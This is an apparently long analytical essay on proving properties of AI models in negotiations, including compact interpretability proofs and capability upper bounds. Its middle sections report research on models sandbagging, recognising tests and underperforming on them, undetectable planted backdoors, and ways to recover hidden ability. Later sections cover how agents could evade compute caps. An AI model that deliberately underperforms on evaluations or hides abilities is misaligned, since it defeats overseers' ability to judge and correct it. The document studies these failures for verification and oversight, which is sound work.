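B can estimate an average score by drawing random tasks, as in a capability test, but the estimate has a margin of error and a small chance of being wrong. A proof from the weights could remove both. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to make such proofs shorter than a run through every input, by reverse-engineering the algorithm a network has learned and using that knowledge to skip some of the computation.

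"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model has about 8,300 weights. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test them all and compare the result with what a shorter proof guarantees.

The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 50 gets over 200,000 times as much as a 40. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on certain simple sequences must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the sequence 7, 20, 50, 12, for instance, it is enough to check sequences that have 50 as their largest number, end in 12 and fill the other places with 50s and copies of one other number from the original.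 This reduces the work by a factor of about four million.

A still shorter proof treats all sufficiently small numbers as a single worst case and bounds different parts of the network separately.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it proves (average over 151 models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Check only simple sequences | about $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 0.9531 |
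| Also lump small numbers together and bound parts separately | about $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 0.702 |
| The same without the correction described below | about $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

The models are equally good in every row, and only the proofs differ. The third proof loses so much because separate worst cases can contradict each other. The worst case for one part may have 3 as the last number, while the worst case for another part has 60. Gross and colleagues recover some of the loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. Without this correction, the bound falls to 0.349.

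A bound on a model's average accuracy, like a random sample, does not prove that a claim holds for every input. A model with a proved accuracy of 0.9531 could still fail on 787,000 inputs.

The method should combine well with zero-knowledge proofs. Each proof has a general part, which shows that a certain calculation gives a valid bound for any weights, and a specific part, which is the result of that calculation for one model. A could show B the general part and use a zero-knowledge proof only for the calculation on its committed weights. But the general part would give B a good idea of how the model works, because A would choose a calculation that suits its model's algorithm. This hardly matters for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, but A might want to hide how a bargaining agent works.

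### Unexplained errors that build up

Gross and colleagues identify an obstacle that gets worse as the network gets larger. An explanation of a network never fits perfectly, and the proof has to allow for the most harm that the unexplained part could do. They replaced three of the model's weight matrices with simple approximations, each of which was close. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the accuracy bound useless.

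The arithmetic is easy to see in a network with many layers. Suppose each layer adds an unexplained error of up to $\delta$ and can magnify earlier errors by a factor of up to $K$. The error after layer $l$ then satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta$$

If $\delta$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 1, the bound after ten layers is 0.1. If $K$ is 3, the bound is 295. In a real network the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest that future work might settle for heuristic arguments about the typical case. Such arguments would give B weaker assurance, because A could have trained its model to be atypical.

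The same build-up occurs in bound propagation. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals instead of CROWN's lines for some of the inner bounds. In a digit network of depth two, this changed the final bounds by less than a ten-millionth. At depth four it changed them by up to 5.6, and at depth six by up to 792.

Follow-up work has extended compact proofs to other small models but not yet to a useful claim about a whole language model. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), describes how two research teams published conflicting accounts of how networks learn group operations, such as finding the single rotation that equals two rotations in a row. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) offered a third account and tested it with compact proofs. The account gave good bounds for a large fraction of the models. Many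 of the models without a bound did not fit the account, which suggests that the method can expose a wrong explanation as well as support a right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four approaches to explaining networks and consider compact proofs promising for similar reasons.

Writing each proof by hand is another bottleneck. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a recipe that could automate it. A crosscoder describes activity across all of a network's layers as a combination of shared features, and the recipe turns this description into a proof. The paper tests the recipe on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The proof adds up errors from layer to layer, much as in the formula above, and the resulting bound for the full model is uninformative. The bounds are informative within a single layer of one common type.

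The paper also shows a way to reduce the errors, which come largely from features that act on the same unit at once. Training the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each unit raised the leading feature's share of the activity from 30 to 80 percent, but made the description about 20 percent less accurate. This is progress on one source of error, but it is unclear whether it would be enough for a model with dozens of layers.

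### The distance to a language-model agent

Loose bounds may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. PANDA's running time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. A plain network with 100 layers of 10,000 units would have about 10 billion weights. Scaled up from 226 seconds, the running time would be about four years on one core, or a day and a half on a thousand cores if the work divided perfectly. A well-funded bargainer could pay for that, but after 100 layers the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything useful.

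Text causes a separate difficulty because it has no natural small neighbourhoods. A word can't change slightly in the way a pixel's brightness can. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, and one can define a box of nearby values around that list. But most points in the box correspond to no text, and a sentence with the same meaning may lie far outside it.

The networks for medical and robot questions show one way around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark uses variants of a sentence made by adding typing errors, replacing words and having another model rephrase it. The input set is the smallest box that contains all the variants. A verifier then checks that a network of about 4,000 weights gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover a rephrasing that falls outside the box, and it takes the much larger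 language model's output as given.

Another approach describes the set of allowed texts directly instead of using neighbourhoods. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a method that only runs the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. It concludes that verification needs a set with a compact description, such as all texts that follow a pattern. The paper also raises two objections to forcing a model's output to change slowly as its input changes. Such a limit depends on distances between lists of numbers rather than on the text itself, and it rules out the sharply focused attention that a model needs to follow an algorithm.

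A could use this by accepting only messages of the form "I offer you" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. There are 101 such messages, so A can run its model on each one and prove the results. But if the agent's reply depends on ten offers, there are about $10^{20}$ possible sequences of offers.

Long runs also make bounds harder to use, because each token a model writes becomes part of its next input. If the bounds can't settle which token comes next, the proof has to follow every possibility, and two possibilities at each of 40 steps make about 1.1 trillion branches. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested models that read a document one token at a time, which is simpler than writing one. On one model of a recent type called Mamba, CROWN finished only 5 of 30 short documents, with a median of 21 minutes per bound. For ordinarily trained ("natural") models,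 no verifier could certify any document.

In one encouraging result for large models, *BEAVER* (2025) reports sound verification of the likely outputs of five language models with 4 to 70 billion weights. The method checks every reply whose probability is above a chosen threshold for private information, insecure code and toxic language. This is feasible because probabilities add up to 1, so at most a million replies of any given length can exceed a threshold of one in a million. However, the set of likely replies is different for each prompt, so a proof about every prompt would still have to cover the $10^{50}$ texts. An opponent would also look for prompts that make a rare reply likely.

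A's most realistic option at present is to build the agent so that the claim concerns only a small part of it. One suggestion, from the paper on the medical and robot benchmark, is to use small verified networks as filters for larger language systems. In a bargain, the language model could handle the conversation while a small network with a few numerical inputs decides which offers to accept. B would also need assurance that the language model can't accept an offer on its own.

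## Proving what a model cannot do

A small verified network can decide which offers A's agent accepts, but B may still worry about the large language model behind it. After the deal, A could take the model out of that arrangement and use it to attack B's computer network. B would therefore like a capability upper bound, a proof that the model is too weak to do damage however A uses it.

Trying to prove that a model cannot do something reverses A's incentives. When A wants to show strength, it looks for the best test set-up, and a weak model is unlikely to pass by luck. If A wants to look harmless instead, it gains from a poor set-up, and even a strong model can fail.

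### Three meanings of "cannot"

The claim "My model cannot break into a network like yours" can mean three things. Below, $W$ is the weights, $s$ is a set-up, $S$ is the set of permitted set-ups, and $k$ is the score that would worry B. $N(W)$ is the set of weights that further training could produce from $W$.

| Meaning | Form | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It fails on these tasks in this set-up | $\mathrm{score}(W, s_0) < k$ | The test run itself |
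| It fails under every prompt and set-up | $\forall s \in S:\ \mathrm{score}(W, s) < k$ | One prompt or tool that works |
| It fails even after further training | $\forall W' \in N(W)\ \forall s \in S:\ \mathrm{score}(W', s) < k$ | One round of training that works |

The first claim is as provable as a capability lower bound, because the same run gives both bounds. Suppose A's committed model solves 100 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, and A proves this score in zero knowledge. The proof shows that the model solved exactly 100. Hoeffding's inequality also works in both directions, so B can be 99 percent confident that the true rate in this set-up is at most 0.100 + 0.048 = 0.148. The main difference is that B should choose the set-up, because A no longer has a reason to choose one in which the model performs well.

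It is hard to prove that a model cannot do something because the claim covers every prompt. Nobody can run every prompt, and universal claims have no short certificate in general. The claim also has to be defined carefully. A prompt could contain a complete attack program and ask the model to repeat it, which almost any language model can do, so "no prompt makes it produce a working attack" is literally false of nearly every model. A and B therefore have to exclude from $S$ any prompt that contains the solution and any tool that does the work by itself. They may well disagree about a prompt that contains half the solution.

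### What 300 failures prove

Suppose B draws 300 tasks at random and the model fails all of them. If its true success rate in this set-up is $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. To get 95 percent confidence, set this to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So B can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. (As a rule of thumb, $n$ failures and no success put the rate below $3/n$.)

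Even an honest result of this kind may not reassure B. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts, so B is safe only if A can't try that many times.

The bigger problem is that the model may be failing on purpose. The calculation puts an upper limit on how often the model succeeds in this set-up, but the model might be able to succeed more often if it tried.

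In a hypothetical deal, A's agent would work inside B's network. B gains 20 if the model cannot attack the network and loses 100 if it can, because B expects A to use the ability. B accepts only if it thinks the chance that the model can attack is below 20/120, or one in six. Before the test, B puts that chance at one in four.

- If every capable model would fail the test on purpose, capable and incapable models both produce 300 failures. B still thinks the chance is one in four, and refuses.
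- If only half of the capable models would do so, and the other half would almost certainly solve something, the chance falls to $0.125/(0.125 + 0.75)$, or about 0.14. B accepts.

Drawing 3,000 tasks instead of 300 would hardly change either result, since a model that fails on purpose can fail all of them. B would gain more by making it harder for the model to hide its ability.

### An auditing game

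Elicitation is the search for prompts, tools or further training that bring out a model's full ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well elicitation works when someone is trying to defeat it.

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they withheld ability on at least one test. The other three did not, but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, that might make them look suspicious. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

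The rules made sure there was a right answer. A sandbagging model had to be able to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test than it did when holding back. The method used to restore its performance could not contain hints about the tasks. An honest model could score no more than 5 percentage points below the model it came from.

| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
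| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Methods | Reading answers, trying prompts, monitoring internal activity | Also training the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. Training then exposed the model it had missed, but the team would still have done better on average by guessing at random.

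Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Training on different tasks did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse.

Restoring a model's ability is more useful in bargaining than detecting deliberate underperformance, because B doesn't need to know why A's model scored low. If one example makes the model capable, A can supply that example as easily as B can, so B should treat the higher score as the model's real ability. The false accusations that hurt the blue team would matter much less to B.

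Taylor and colleagues caution that they had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, and that all the tasks had clear right answers. They also warn that ability may be harder to restore in a model that holds back in pursuit of its own goals. The method is also limited in bargaining because someone has to supply the correct answers. If neither B nor any model it can use is able to do a task, B has nothing to train on, and the abilities B most wants to rule out may be of this kind.

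### Recovering withheld ability in 2026

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered ability without any training. They recorded a model's internal activity when it worked honestly and when it held back, and took the average difference as a direction $v$. Then they ran the model again and changed the activity $h$ at a few chosen layers:

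$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^{*} v$$

This replaces the activity's component along $v$ with $t^{*}$, the value it has when the model is honest. In the model Le and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the inserted value passed a threshold and then rose sharply. They think this is why earlier methods, which only nudged the activity, often failed.

They measured success as the share they recovered of the gap between a model's score when it holds back and its full score. If a model scores 25 when it holds back and 85 when it doesn't, recovering 95 percent of the gap means a score of 82. On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, they recovered 94 to 101 percent. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction.

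The method did less well elsewhere, recovering only 44 percent on a model that another team had released. A direction that worked on one kind of suppression did not work on others, and the method failed entirely on one kind. The method also needs some record of the model's activity when it is honest, and an A that is hiding something has no reason to provide one.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares several elicitation methods on models with suppression built into their weights. The paper's own method identifies the attention heads (small units that move information between positions in a text) whose links with related heads weaken most when the model holds back, and trains adjustments to those heads alone. The table gives the models' accuracy after elicitation, in percent.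 Kind 2 is the suppression that Le and colleagues did not overcome.

| Method | Kind 1, base model | Kind 1, chat model | Kind 2, base model | Kind 2, chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
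| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning restored every sandbagging model in the auditing game, but it did badly here on kind 1, where a few examples in the prompt worked much better. On the base model with kind 2, fine-tuning worked better than the examples. An inspector who relied on any one of the four older methods would have badly underestimated at least one of these models.

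Fine-tuning results also vary by chance. In a separate test on science questions, fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights gave an average accuracy of 77 percent over five trials, with a spread of about 32 points either way. An inspector who ran only one trial might have concluded that the model was weak.

Both studies used kind 1 Mistral models from the same earlier benchmark. Le and colleagues recovered 94 and 99 percent of the gap, but they could compare each model with itself at full ability. Niyigaba and colleagues did not have whatever unlocked the models, so their position was closer to B's.

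All of these researchers could find out the models' true ability, so they could tell how much of it they had recovered. B can't, so B doesn't know when to stop, and the best score B reaches is another capability lower bound. Le and colleagues describe editing weights or internal activity as a way to get more conservative, "upper-bound estimates" of ability. These are only estimates, because a failed attempt doesn't rule out a better method.

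### Models that notice the test

A model that can tell a test from real use can deliberately underperform on tests alone. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a signal in the internal activity of Meta's openly available Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that partly separates test prompts from real ones. Given one of each, the signal ranked them correctly about 82 percent of the time. When they applied it to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception, it marked 37, 81, 94 and 100 percent of the prompts as tests.

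They also tried to undo sandbagging on questions about hazardous knowledge, where the model scored 58.6 percent at full ability and 15.6 percent when holding back. Adjusting internal features recovered at most 25 percent of the gap. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting the model was in real use recovered 83 percent.

One of the 2026 models that Le and colleagues studied answered about 85 percent of questions correctly in ordinary use, but only 4 percent when the prompt suggested an evaluation, even if the wording of the suggestion was absent from its training. The questions were multiple choice, so the 4 percent is suspicious because random guessing should score higher. But checking for scores below chance catches only careless sandbagging, since a model that lowered its score to chance level would pass.

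Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

B can try to make its tests look like real use, but a formal proof makes this harder because A knows which runs it has to prove and may be able to signal this to the model. Fixing the instructions stops A from telling the model to fail, but a model that learned in training to recognise the kind of task B sends could still underperform on it.

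### Hidden behaviour that no inspector can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved, in a result that Wurm describes, that under standard cryptographic assumptions whoever trains a model can plant hidden behaviour in it that no efficient inspector can find. Better tools might have prevented the inspectors' failures described so far, but they would not let inspectors efficiently find every hidden behaviour.

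Universal claims about a network are hard to verify in the worst case, but most networks may still be easy to check. The cryptographic result concerns one particular way of planting behaviour, for which no efficient detector works. Wurm points out that neither result implies the other.

The theorem applies to an inspector who receives a finished model. The developer may know more than that inspector, so the theorem does not rule out the developer proving that the model has no hidden behaviour.

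A property can be impossible to detect in practice and still be easy to prove for someone who has the right certificate. For example, if someone multiplies large primes together, nobody knows an efficient way to tell from the product alone whether it has two prime factors or three. The person who made it can prove the answer by showing the factors, or by giving a zero-knowledge proof that keeps them secret.

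The theorem does restrict where such a certificate could come from. If an honest developer could always compute it quickly from the finished weights, an inspector with the weights could too. The inspector could then tell honest models from tampered ones, because a tampered model has no valid certificate. The theorem rules this out for the networks it covers. An honest developer would therefore need either something the inspector lacks, such as a training record that includes the random numbers used, or a different kind of network, designed from the start so that its behaviour is easy to bound.

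It might therefore be possible to meet B's request, but there is no guarantee that a certificate exists. A model may have no hidden behaviour even if nobody has a short proof of this. A proof that nobody planted anything also wouldn't show that the model is bad at attacking networks, since it can become good at this without anyone intending it.

### After further training

Under the third meaning of "cannot", a claim is almost always false unless it limits the training. With enough training, A could in principle turn its weights into those of any other model with the same layout, including a very capable one. A claim that allowed unlimited training would therefore be about the layout rather than A's weights.

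$N(W)$ could be limited by distance, so that it contains all weights close to the current ones. If a model has 10 billion weights and each can stay as it is or move one step up or down, there are $3^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible models, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. The claim has to hold for each of them on every prompt. Proving a claim for all these weights and all inputs is at least as hard as proving it for all inputs with the current weights alone.

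B would learn very little by sampling the neighbours at random. In the table above, adding random noise to the weights brought out far less ability than training a few selected heads did. Changes that restore an ability are rare, but training is good at finding them.

A claim that limits effort, such as "no training on 16 or fewer examples makes the model capable", is closer to what B cares about. It is no easier to prove by trying every case, because there are far too many possible examples.

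The claim can also be false when nobody has hidden anything, since some honest models in the auditing game improved with training. A proof about the possible effects of training would have to cover what A might do later, when B may no longer be able to check.

### How developers argue inability today

AI companies already make claims about what their models cannot do, but they support them with judgement and test results instead of proofs. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 claims that Claude Opus 4.6 has an "inability to undermine the alignment assessment", partly on the grounds that it is not reliable enough on complex tasks. In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview's deception abilities did not "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". By August, the corresponding claim in the *Risk Report* was that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

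*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the evidence for the August claim. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively. Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise.

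This objection is serious because it makes the argument partly circular. A model's failures are good evidence of weakness if it can't sandbag well. But showing that it can't means putting an upper bound on another capability, and a good sandbagger would also fail tests of its sandbagging ability. Evidence from outside the tests, such as the abilities of earlier models, can help but isn't proof.

Another limit of tests is that they give an upper bound on a model's abilities only if they include tasks the model fails. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to bound the model's abilities quickly, but could not. It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices in an open-ended task. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)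 describes the same difficulty at Anthropic, whose best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument about misalignment in another METR review, from October, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied only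 on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not independently measure what the models can do. But it means that the reassuring conclusion depended largely on a claim about what the models cannot do, which is the hardest kind of claim to prove.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verification, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more concrete evidence first. "Strong covert capabilities" does seem far from a predicate that a computer could check.

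These arguments would be even weaker in a bargain. A safety report relies on the developer having honestly tried to find out what its model can do. B can't assume this about A if A benefits from looking harmless, and A may have hidden the ability.

### "Not within this much effort"

A can retreat to a more modest claim, that a stated amount of elicitation does not make the model capable. This has two versions, and only one is easy to prove:

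- "This particular procedure fails" is a point claim. A commits to its weights, and B then sends a list of prompts, training examples and random numbers. A carries out the procedure and proves in zero knowledge that the best score stayed below $k$. A training step is also ordinary arithmetic, so a proof can in principle cover it, though at a higher cost than for a plain run.
- "Every procedure that costs less than this fails" is a universal claim again.

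The easier version may be enough, because B needs only to become confident enough to accept the deal. In the earlier example, B starts with a one in four chance that the model is capable and accepts if it falls below one in six. If the procedure exposes a capable model with probability $d$, then after a failed search the chance is

$$\frac{0.25(1-d)}{0.25(1-d) + 0.75}$$

This is below one in six if $d$ is more than 0.4. So a procedure that misses more than half of capable models could still be good enough for this deal. If a mistake would cost B 1,000 instead of 100, $d$ would have to be about 0.94.

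Nobody has a reliable figure for $d$. Training restored both sandbagging models in the final round of the auditing game, but two successes out of two are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as low as 22 percent. Le and colleagues succeeded in eleven cases out of eleven, which would support a rate of at least 76 percent. Both figures assume that A's model resembles a random draw from the kinds of model tested. A dishonest A would choose the kind of suppression that the procedure handles worst, so B should reveal the procedure only after A has committed.

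The value of the claim also depends on who would have to make the effort. If A is honest and its model has an undiscovered ability, A would have to search for it as B did, and B's failed search is good evidence that this would take a lot of effort. But if A hid the ability, A already knows how to recover it and could do so with almost no effort.

Such a claim also goes out of date. A 2025 benchmark concluded that steering a model's internal activity does not bring out hidden ability, but in 2026 Le and colleagues recovered nearly all of the hidden ability in two of that benchmark's own models. B might reasonably accept such a proof for a one-month deal and refuse it for a five-year one.

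## Limits on ability that follow from architecture, computing budget or training data

A model can fail a test on purpose, but its number of layers, available computing power and training text stay the same however hard it tries. If any of these made an attack on B's network impossible, A could prove that its model is harmless without asking B to trust a low test score.

### What a transformer can work out in one pass

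A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and the prompt passes through each of them once before the first token of the answer appears. A longer prompt adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers. Any transformer should therefore fail at tasks that need many sequential steps once those tasks are long enough.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results that make this precise. They compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no questions that circuits can answer within these limits:

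- The longest path from input to output has the same length however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.
- Each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or "majority" (are more than half of my inputs 1?), and can have any number of inputs.

A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention is the hardest operation to replace because it averages over all positions in the text, but majority gates can compute such averages at a fixed depth. Since the number of layers is also fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth.

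This probably excludes working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a long list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five. Circuits with two inputs per gate can solve this problem if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the number of shuffles. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits could track the cups, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, which most experts doubt.

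*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a task closer to ordinary reasoning. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in any order and names a starting point, and the model has to name the last point on the same chain. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any number of layers there is a chain length at which every choice of weights falls short of full accuracy by at least some fixed amount.

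The conjecture remains unproved, and nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The lack of a proof hardly matters for a bargain, since zero-knowledge proofs also rest on unproved assumptions.

### Written-out steps remove the limit

A single-layer transformer can solve the chain task if it is allowed to write down each point it reaches. At each step, it attends to the link that starts at the current point and writes down where that link leads. Each step is another pass through the network, so the transformer doesn't need more layers.

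Kolaitis and Sengupta list what a transformer can decide with different numbers of written steps. Some of the results assume a simplified form of attention.

| Steps the model may write for an input of length $n$ | What it can decide |
| --- | --- |
| None, or about $\log n$ | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time |
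| No limit | Anything that a computer can decide |

An agent could easily prove how many layers its network has, because current proof systems fix the layout in advance. But the set-up determines how many forward passes the network runs, and any agent that can negotiate already writes thousands of tokens, each of which takes a pass. So the architecture doesn't rule out attacks by an agent that is allowed to keep writing.

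### A theorem about growing inputs and a network of fixed size

Even for one-pass answers, the theorem reveals little about a particular model. It guarantees that some chain is too long, but not whether that chain has fifty links or a trillion. For any fixed input length, a very shallow circuit can answer any yes-or-no question by listing every input whose answer is "yes". The list may be impossibly large, but TC⁰ limits only how circuit size grows with input length.

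The length at which the model fails may also be far beyond any that B cares about. According to earlier work cited in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, a transformer can tell whether two points in a graph are connected, without writing out any steps, if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. This is plausible because each round of copying can double the distance covered. If every point starts by storing the next one, the first round can give it the point two links ahead, the second round the point four ahead, and so on. Twenty rounds cover about a million links. If each round takes up to five layers, a model with 100 layers could in principle follow a million-link chain in one pass.

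Trained models can also fail at tasks well inside TC⁰. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) asked several models whether a string of bits had more ones than zeros, which a single majority gate can answer. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini failed on fairly small cases. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that such models can pass only a little information accurately from one part of a text to another. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning first, did very well on the same kinds of task but used a great many tokens. B can therefore infer little about whether A's model can do a task from the task's complexity class.

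### Counting operations

A limit on total computation seems more promising, because no task gets done in fewer operations than it needs. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, build an argument on this:

1. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, a model performs about $N^2 d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The count doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. On their system, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performed 109,243,372,873 operations for any prompt of 17 tokens.
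2. By the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, a substantially larger time limit always makes some additional problems solvable.
3. So if a prompt contains a task of size $n$, with $n$ less than $N$, that takes $n^3$ operations or more, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

Step 3 doesn't follow. In a prompt of 17 tokens, $n$ is at most 16, so $n^3$ is at most 4,096, while the model performs 109 billion operations. That is about 6.4 billion per token, or two for each of its weights. At this rate, $n^3$ doesn't exceed the model's operation count until $n$ is about 80,000, or higher if one includes the growing number of operations that attention requires.

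The time hierarchy theorem also shows only that some hard problems exist, not that a given task is one of them. Matrix multiplication, which Sikka and Sikka offer as an example, takes about $n^3$ steps by the standard method, and this is less than $N^2$ at every size. Two $n \times n$ matrices have $2n^2$ entries, so a prompt that contains them has more than $2n^2$ tokens, and $N^2$ is more than $4n^4$.

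The paper's example of checking another agent's work is a claim that a certain route is the shortest through 20 cities. Comparing it with every other route means checking about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes. The paper assumes that the checker uses no heuristics or approximations, but some exact methods are much faster. A textbook method from the 1960s builds up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities, and needs roughly $20^2 \times 2^{20}$ steps, or 420 million. This doesn't show that a language model could do it in one pass, but the number of operations doesn't rule it out.

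### Longer reasoning, tools and memorised answers

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, because each step still has the same limited complexity and the budget for reasoning tokens is far too small for many complex tasks. The first reason fails because many limited steps can add up to a long computation, as the table of written steps shows. The second is correct, but it means that the limit comes from the token budget rather than the model. With the 100 million tokens that the UK AI Security Institute allowed in its cyber tests, even this small Llama model would perform at least $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations.

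Tools weaken the argument further, because a model can write a program for the route problem in a few hundred tokens and run it on an ordinary processor. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model, although they also mention agents in their theorem.

Stored answers are the most serious problem for B. The time hierarchy theorem concerns solving every instance of a problem from scratch, but an attacker needs to solve only one. If A spends a year of computing time looking for a flaw in B's software and then trains its model on the result, the model can exploit the flaw with very little computation. Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't properly carry out the task, but B would suffer the same damage whether the model found the flaw itself or recalled it from training.

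### The version that survives

Suppose a task takes at least $M$ operations for anyone who starts with the information that A's agent has. If all the agent's runs, tools, copies and helpers together perform fewer than $M$ operations, the agent cannot complete the task, however it is prompted or trained and whatever hidden abilities it has.

For example, suppose B protects a file with a random 128-bit key, and the file can be opened only by guessing the key. An agent limited to $10^{25}$ operations can try at most $10^{25}$ of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible keys, so its chance of success is below one in ten trillion. B still has to assume that the cipher has no shortcut.

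Outside cryptography, B will rarely know $M$. Nobody has shown that breaking into a company network takes any particular amount of computation, and GPT-6.2 Astra did it on the institute's hardest range at a median cost of $168. A cap low enough to prevent that would probably prevent most useful work too. The institute's results improved with larger token budgets, so a looser cap could still weaken A's agent, but B couldn't calculate by how much.

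B should also ask for the cap to cover total operations, because a limit on the context window restricts memory but not how long the agent can run. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* gives Sokoban puzzles as an example of a problem that needs only modest memory but, as far as anyone knows, can take an enormous amount of time.

A can build a counter into its agent and prove that the committed program stops after, say, a million tokens. The proof is easy, and the cap avoids the undecidability that comes with unlimited computation. But the proof covers only that program, and A could start a second copy or run the same weights without the counter. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation took place, but not that A ran nothing else. To enforce the cap, B would need meters on all the machines A could use, or a neutral party that holds the weights and runs the agent.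 The guarantee then comes from control of the hardware, and a proof about the weights adds little.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A could instead claim that its model was not trained on any text about attacking networks. Researchers have tested leaving other subjects out of training data, mostly medicine and biology.

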